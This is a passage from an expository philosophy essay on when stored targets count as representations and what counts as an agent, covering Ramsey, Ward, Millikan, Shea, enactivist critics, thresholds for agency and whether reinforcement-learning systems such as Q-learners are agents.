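In the 30 years before his accident, K.C. had learned what money buys, what a bank does and how long a year lasts, probably with the help of the episodic memory he later lost. D.A. told Kwan that he chose by estimating inflation and interest rates, which he knew about from his former profession. Their results show that someone can value a distant reward after losing the ability to recall the past, but not whether someone who never had that ability could learn to do so.

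People who have had amnesia since early life would provide a better test. One of them, H.C., described both past and future events poorly when Kwan, Rosenbaum and a colleague tested her with single words. When other researchers later gave her full sentences, such as an instruction to imagine walking along a busy fishing harbour, she could imagine the scenes. Normal choices about money would therefore be hard to interpret in her case, because she might be using the ability that K.C. had lost.

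## When a stored target counts as a representation and its user as an agent

When a motor neuron in the spinal cord fires, a muscle contracts a moment later. The firing seems only to cause the contraction, not to be about it. So a state can bring about something that is not yet present without representing it. Perhaps the stored targets of ants, flies and rats do no more than this, and calling them "about" a nest or a pellet adds nothing to a list of their causes and effects. Chisholm treated the cash register's "knowledge" that 7 and 5 are 12 the same way.

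Whether these animals are agents is a separate question from whether they have representations. Some philosophers attribute agency to creatures that represent nothing, while others deny that machines are agents even when they have many representations.

### What a representation has to do

In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), the philosopher William Ramsey argued that scientists call too many things representations. Ward (2026) explains in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* that Ramsey wanted to know what makes a state work as a representation at all, before anyone asks why it represents a nest rather than a feeder. For Ramsey, a state is a representation only if its being about something matters to how the system uses it. Responding reliably to something isn't enough, since the immune system responds reliably to infections but we would not normally say that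 its job is to represent them.

Ramsey's examples were mostly *descriptive* states, which carry information about how things are, like the fly's heading signal. Ward asks the same question about *directive* states, which shape what a system does. Philosophers often test a descriptive state by asking whether it can occur without the thing it represents, as when someone thinks of a bagel with no bagel in the room. That test doesn't help with directive states, because every one of them, including the motor neuron's, occurs before what it brings about and would therefore pass.

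Ward calls a state like the motor neuron's firing a *trigger*, since it reliably produces one specific behaviour. The heart's contractions are triggers too. They distribute oxygen round the body, but they do not represent a command to distribute it. In her view, a directive state is a representation if and only if it meets two conditions:

- It contributes specifically to an outcome, which means roughly that small changes in the state produce small changes in the outcome. Activity in the cerebellum that keeps a person upright helps her throw a ball, but it doesn't represent throwing, because it contributes to almost everything she does.
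- It can bring about that outcome through different behaviours. Someone who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner might go to the shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden.

The second condition concerns what the state could do. A brain state that has always produced grasping by the same movement still represents grasping if it would produce a different movement after the loss of a finger. This resembles the counterfactual account of the cat at the mousehole, but Ward's conditionals are about a state inside the animal, so a physical difference distinguishes a cat waiting for a mouse from one waiting for cream.

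Whether a system represents something depends on what counts as a different behaviour. A heart can beat 80 or 90 times a minute, and a motor neuron releases its chemical signal at several points on the muscle. If these are different behaviours, the heart and the neuron represent after all. Ward suggests that scientists' purposes might determine which differences matter, but then the same state could be a representation in one study and not in another. Alternatively, two behaviours might be different only if the part of the system that uses the state treats them differently, which she admits could turn out to be circular. She correctly points out that theories of perception have the same problem with what counts as a different stimulus, but this does not solve it.

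### Satisfaction conditions without success

A salmon swims toward a stream that has dried up. Its internal state never brings it back to the stream, so we can't determine what the state specifies from what it achieves. Theories based on biological function instead explain what the state specifies in terms of the past.

Ruth Millikan, who developed the best-known theory of this kind in 1984, defined a trait's function as the effects for which natural selection preserved it. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, because pumping helped earlier animals survive and reproduce. Millikan applied the same idea to representations. One mechanism produces a state and another, the *consumer*, uses it. A directive state's *satisfaction condition* is, roughly, the result the consumer has the function of producing when the state guides it. The salmon's state is satisfied if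 the fish reaches its birth stream, and this condition stays the same even when the stream is dry.

But natural selection cannot have preserved a state for guiding fish to this particular stream, since earlier generations may have hatched elsewhere. Millikan can answer this objection with the example of honeybees. A bee that has found nectar dances on the comb, and the angle of her dance from the vertical matches the angle between the food and the sun. Selection preserved the general rule connecting dances with directions. A dance at 40 degrees to the right therefore directs other bees to fly 40 degrees to the right of the sun, even if no bee has ever danced at that angle before, and even if the flowers are gone. The salmon's memory of its stream can get a satisfaction condition from a general rule in the same way.

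Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) holds that both learning and evolution can establish functions. He starts from outcomes that a system produces reliably in varied circumstances, and produces because they were beneficial or rewarded in the past. On his account, inner states have content when their relations to the world help to explain how the system succeeds at such tasks. The account suits targets like the rat's food pellet, which the rat's ancestors never encountered.

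These theories solve Brentano's problem of the missing object without requiring a relation to something that doesn't exist, because the state is related only to a real history and a real rule. However, they make content depend on the past, so a molecule-for-molecule copy of a salmon, assembled by accident this morning, would swim exactly as the original does but its states would specify nothing. Some philosophers accept this, while others take it as a reason to look for functions in how the animal is organised now.

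History can also leave it unclear which result matters. A bee's ancestors benefited from their flights because the flights took them in a certain direction, to a certain place, and to nectar. The plankton that keep to a steady level of light pose the same problem, and function theorists disagree about how to solve it.

### A thermostat, a fly and a rat

A thermostat set to 72 degrees gets its function from the people who built it and turned the dial. Its setting has a satisfaction condition, a room at 72 degrees, which stays the same even if the furnace breaks. Whether the setting is also a representation is harder to decide. It meets Ward's condition of specificity, since turning the dial to 71 gives a slightly cooler room. But if the thermostat controls only a furnace, it can warm the room in just one way. Ward decides against representation in a similar device, the Watt governor, whose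 spinning arms regulate a steam engine's speed by opening and closing a valve. The arms can move the valve only by pushing on the same set of linked parts.

If the thermostat also controls an air conditioner, the same dial setting produces heating in January and cooling in July. These look like two behaviours with one outcome. Ward's theory doesn't clearly settle whether adding the air conditioner makes the setting a representation or whether switching machines on and off is too slight a variation to count.

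The fly's goal signal is a better candidate. The same bump of activity can turn the fly left or right, depending on which way it is facing, and moving the bump with a laser changed the fly's heading. The signal therefore contributes specifically to an outcome through different movements. Ward reaches a similar conclusion about an imaginary animal whose navigation system guides it back to its birthplace, by swimming or flying as conditions require. The philosopher Carolyn Price had denied that such a system represents a goal, because its movements always serve the same function. Ward's view is more plausible, since an animal with one destination needs to adjust its route as much as an animal with several.

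Function theories can also explain what a laser-induced bump specifies. No past success produced that particular bump, but the steering circuit uses it by the same rule as any other, so it specifies a heading. It doesn't specify food, because the steering cells use only a direction, though a fly returning to an odour plume may benefit by finding vinegar.

A rat's memory of food has two parts, a memory that the lever earns pellets and the value the rat places on the pellets. The first part is descriptive, and it is false during the test, when the lever delivers nothing. It gives the rat a target only if the rat also values the pellets. Together, the two parts can lead the rat to press a lever, pull a chain or go to the food tray, depending on what has worked, so they pass Ward's test. Learning gives them a satisfaction condition, getting pellets, which remains their satisfaction condition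 even while the lever delivers none.

When a rat presses a lever out of habit, by contrast, nothing that controls the press specifies food. The rat might still press with either paw, and some state in its motor system might represent getting the lever down. So the same movement can involve a representation of one outcome but not of another.

### Behaviour without inner stand-ins

Many philosophers and psychologists think this approach credits the agent with too much internal representation. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found that people who watch a film of moving triangles and circles readily describe them as chasing and hiding. Hommel (2021), in *GOALIATH*, warns that scientists may do the same with a rat in a maze. The goal makes the rat's path easier to describe, but it may be represented only in the observer's head. Valentino Braitenberg designed imaginary vehicles with only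 a few sensors and motors that would seem to an observer to have likes and fears.

Schlosser's *Embodied cognition and temporally extended agency* describes how this suspicion became a research programme. Its advocates start from *skilled coping*, such as driving a familiar car or improvising in a jazz band. A pianist who needed a separate representation for every finger movement would have an enormous number of them and would probably play badly. It seems simpler to say that the pianist has a skill and responds directly to the music. Radical advocates hope to explain all thought and action without representations. Raleigh, in *Tolerant Enactivist Cognitive Science*, defends the claim that psychologists need not attribute content to inner processes, but not the stronger claim that doing so is a confusion.

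In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama address the obvious difficulty of absent targets. They compare behaviour to a ball rolling on an elastic blanket, whose slopes and hollows guide the ball and are reshaped by its weight. A goal is like a hollow that many paths lead to, and it need not be written down anywhere. They identify the agent with the whole organisation that shapes the blanket, including the body, its habits and its surroundings, rather than with the ball. A migrating bird needs no inner picture of its breeding ground to keep heading there after climate change has ruined it, because the bird's past has shaped how it responds to the world.

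They see that a hollow alone is not a goal. If a system's goal were wherever it ended up, it could never fail, and the main goal of every living thing would be to die. They therefore require purposeful behaviour to begin in relation to the goal, adjust to disturbances and obstacles along the way, and end appropriately. This means that the agent moves on to something else if it succeeds, and if it fails, it tries again, changes its method or gives up for another goal that fits its wider way of life. All this matters to the agent because its habits depend on one another and need continued activity to survive, as the organs of a body do.

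Their main case is a mistake that infants make at 8 to 12 months. An experimenter hides a toy at place A, and the infant finds it. After at least three rounds, the experimenter hides the toy at place B while the infant watches. If the infant has to wait a few seconds, it reaches for A again. The error becomes more common with more rounds at A. Older infants make it only after longer waits, about five seconds at 10 months compared with three at 8 months, and it disappears at around a year.

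Infants do significantly better on the B trials if they stand up for them after sitting for the earlier ones. Posture should not matter if the infant simply had a wrong belief about where the toy was. Infants also make no consistent error when the experimenters measure where they look instead of where they reach. Barandiaran and Rama conclude that the mistake comes from poor coordination between two competing tendencies. Repeated reaching has left a motor memory that pulls the infant toward A, while a short-term memory of the hiding pulls it toward B.

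This is a good explanation of the error, and it shows that memory can direct a reach without taking the form of a belief about a location. It is less convincing as an argument against stored targets, because the short-term memory persists when the toy is out of sight, differs according to where the experimenter hid it, and affects what the infant does, which is all that a stored target requires. Barandiaran and Rama could reply that the memory is a bodily tendency and has no content. But infants who look correctly at B while reaching for A are using information about B to direct their gaze, though not their reach, and a tendency to make one particular reach would not explain that. Barandiaran and Rama themselves allow that theorists might describe an agent's readiness for what has not yet happened as either a disposition or a representation.

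### Are absent targets "representation-hungry"?

Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio replied in 1994 that the sceptics' favourite examples were too easy. A skilled driver can respond to the road because the road is there. But when someone deliberates about next year or about something that doesn't exist, nothing in their surroundings can guide them, so something in the agent must stand in for what is absent. Clark and Toribio called such problems *representation-hungry*.

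Schlosser reports an answer from Jan Degenaar and Erik Myin, who suggest that imagining is re-enacting past experiences and combining them in new ways. If perceiving involves no representations, then re-enacting a perception need not involve them either. On this account, a thirsty man who imagines water is partly doing again what he did when he saw it. The proposal is close to Aristotle's view that imagination resembles the perception that produced it. It still needs a lasting trace of the perception, as the opposing view does. The two sides disagree about whether the content of that trace helps to explain what the man does.

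Experiments on human action give some support to the view that stored targets have content. According to Hommel, people start a movement faster when its expected consequence matches it, for instance when a press on the left will have an effect on the left. The consequence has not occurred yet, so it cannot speed up the movement. Hommel infers that people learn what their movements bring about and activate a code for that result before they act. In his theory, however, many criteria, from hunger to an experimenter's instructions, compete to select an action, and he denies that a single inner "goal" controls behaviour.

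Schlosser also answers the charge that representations make skilled action clumsy, pointing to theories of motor control in which practice builds *motor schemata*. These are sets of commands that represent the result of a movement and run without attention. A beginner on the guitar has to place each finger, but an experienced player only has to intend the chord, or even the tune.

Schlosser argues that planning cannot be reduced to thinking about absent or abstract things, and that it would be very difficult to explain without representations even if the sceptics could explain such thinking. A woman who plans to visit her sister next month must buy a ticket before she travels, turn down an invitation for the same weekend, and find another train if hers is cancelled. Her plan has to guide each of these choices in a different way. A sceptic could attribute each choice to a separate disposition,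 but it would then be a coincidence that they all fit the same visit. A single state that specifies the visit explains why they fit, which is the kind of explanation that Ward thinks justifies talk of directive representation.

The need for representation is therefore strongest when one remembered target has to guide many different actions, and weaker when a past event has only left a tendency to act in one way. The target's absence alone does not establish that a representation is needed.

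### Four thresholds for agency

Philosophers of action have mostly studied people who act on beliefs, desires and intentions. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, beings that cannot act intentionally may still be genuine agents, and some philosophers explain agency without mental states that cause behaviour. The table compares four criteria for what counts as an agent.

| Threshold | What the agent must do | Memory required | Example |
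|---|---|---|---|
| Self-correcting behaviour | Reduce departures from an outcome | None | Homing torpedo |
| Burge's primitive agency | Act as a whole organism in ways that serve its needs | None | Swimming paramecium |
| Goal-directed action | Adjust to what an action causes and what the result is worth | The action's outcome, and the outcome's value | Rat that presses less for spoiled food |
| Bratman's planning | Form an intention and organise later choices around it | The intention, until it is time to act | Woman arranging to visit her sister |

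If self-correction is enough for agency, thermostats count as agents and, on most definitions, pendulums are hard to exclude, as the systems theories showed. In 2009 Tyler Burge proposed a threshold for agency that excludes such machines but is still very low. A paramecium, a single-celled pond organism, swims by beating thousands of tiny hairs in coordination. The whole organism swims, whereas digestion happens inside it. Burge counts the swimming as agency, although he thinks the paramecium perceives and represents nothing. On similar grounds, *E. coli* is at least a candidate for agency. Its few seconds of chemical memory aid its swimming but would not be part of what makes it an agent.

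The third threshold is goal-directed action in the narrow sense, which Heyes and Dickinson tied to belief and desire. An animal can meet it with general knowledge of the outcome and its value, without remembering any particular meal.

None of these thresholds is the same as having a stored target. A homing ant steers by a stored target, which is more than a paramecium has to do, but we can say this without showing that the ant would stop running if the nest lost its value. In *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, Butterfill (2001) argues that some purposive actions occur without any awareness of reasons, while others occur because the agent is aware of reasons, and that the two kinds need different explanations. If so, facts about an animal's history, of the sort Millikan relies on, might explain the ant's run without also having to explain a person's considered choice.

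Michael Bratman sets the highest threshold in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). He thinks an intention is more than a strong desire. Once the woman intends to visit her sister, she stops deliberating about whether to go and starts working out how. *Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026) challenges this order using *reinforcement learning*, the study of how a system can learn from rewards which actions to take. It treats planning as using a model of the environment to simulate the results of possible actions.

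Suppose a person chooses between two doors. The left door leads to room X 70 per cent of the time and to room Y otherwise, and the right door has the reverse odds. The best option in X pays out 40 per cent of the time, and the best in Y 80 per cent. The chances of a payout are

left: (0.7 × 0.4) + (0.3 × 0.8) = 0.52

right: (0.3 × 0.4) + (0.7 × 0.8) = 0.68

The right door is better. If the best option in Y falls to 20 per cent, the values become 0.34 and 0.26, and the left door is better. People's choices in such tasks reflect both the odds of reaching each room and what they can get there. Because the calculation combines the routes and the payouts, the person does not settle on an end before looking for means.

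This counts against Bratman's account as a description of how people choose, but not as a description of what an intention does after the choice. Someone who has calculated that a visit next month is best would have to recalculate every day, and might get a different answer each time, unless the result persisted. Patients with amnesia such as K.C., who could choose sensibly but would probably struggle to retain a decision, might therefore meet the threshold for goal-directed action but not Bratman's.

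### Learning machines as agents

Reinforcement-learning researchers routinely call their systems "agents". Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, asks whether they are right. He begins with the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that an output counts as an action only if the system has learned to produce it in response to an inner state, because of what that state indicates. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets meets this condition, but a thermostat does not, because its builders set up the connection between its inner state and its output.

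Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions count too many systems as agents. AlexNet, a program from 2012, learned to sort images into 1,000 categories by receiving the correct label after each attempt. It meets the conditions, but it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. Its answer to one image has no effect on which image comes next. A reinforcement learner receives only a score, and its outputs do affect what it encounters afterwards, so it can learn to act for the sake of a later reward. Butlin calls this *instrumental* behaviour and thinks it is what makes the learner an agent.

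A common method, *Q-learning*, stores an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward to expect after action *a* in situation *s*. After each action, the system adjusts its estimate in the direction of the error

*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

*R* is the reward just received, *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that in a game a left turn earns 1 point and ends the round, while a right turn earns nothing but leads to a room where one move earns 10. All estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and for simplicity the system corrects the whole error at once. After the system tries the move in the room, its estimate for that move rises to 10. The next time it turns right, the error is 0 + (0.9 × 10) − 0 = 9, so its estimate for a right turn rises to 9. The estimate for a left turn is only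 1, so the system gives up the immediate point to reach the room.

The system has stored the number 9, which carries no information about what is in the room. If the 10 points disappeared while it was elsewhere, it would still turn right until it learned from experience that they were gone. It would fail the outcome-devaluation test, as a rat acting from habit does. So Butlin's minimal agents can fall below the threshold for goal-directed action, even though he thinks their history of learning is enough to give them goals.

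A *model-based* system also stores what each action leads to, so it can work out the new value before it moves. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, concludes that systems that search forward through a model can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) holds that any agent, animal or machine, must be able to model what its actions would bring about, which would exclude the simple Q-learner. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that learners without a model have a kind of intentionality like that of fast, automatic thinking in people.

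All these proposals concern how a system pursues a goal. Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, adds that an agent's goals must also cohere. His example is a guest at a buffet who wants to eat a great deal but also wants his friends to think well of him. If he kept changing which goal mattered more, he would keep undoing his own work. Philosophers who infer goals from patterns of behaviour already assume some coherence, because they cannot infer goals from erratic behaviour. Those who look for real inner representations cannot take coherence for granted, because a machine might represent several goals accurately and calculate well how to achieve each one, yet make no progress.

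In Shea's view, a system's degree of agency therefore also depends on mechanisms that keep its goals consistent, and engineers who want artificial agents will have to provide these mechanisms by design or training. The need grows as the ways of choosing actions become more complex. Shea can't be requiring full coherence, since people fall well short of it. For the trade-offs between goals to stay stable, memory or an inherited setting must also preserve the goals' relative importance from one choice to the next.

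Shea takes the phrase "robust agency" from *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, a 2024 report by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues. The phrase means pursuing goals through real inner states such as beliefs, desires and intentions, rather than merely behaving as if one had them. The report argues that robust agency, like consciousness, might be enough to make an AI system matter morally for its own sake, and that there is a realistic possibility that some systems will have one or the other in the near future. Many philosophers think that only beings capable of feeling have interests that count, so the argument needs an ethical premise, which no theory of representation can supply. It also needs a standard for robust agency, and if Shea is right, planning ability alone will not meet that standard, because a system can plan well for each of its goals and still have no settled view of which matters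 more.
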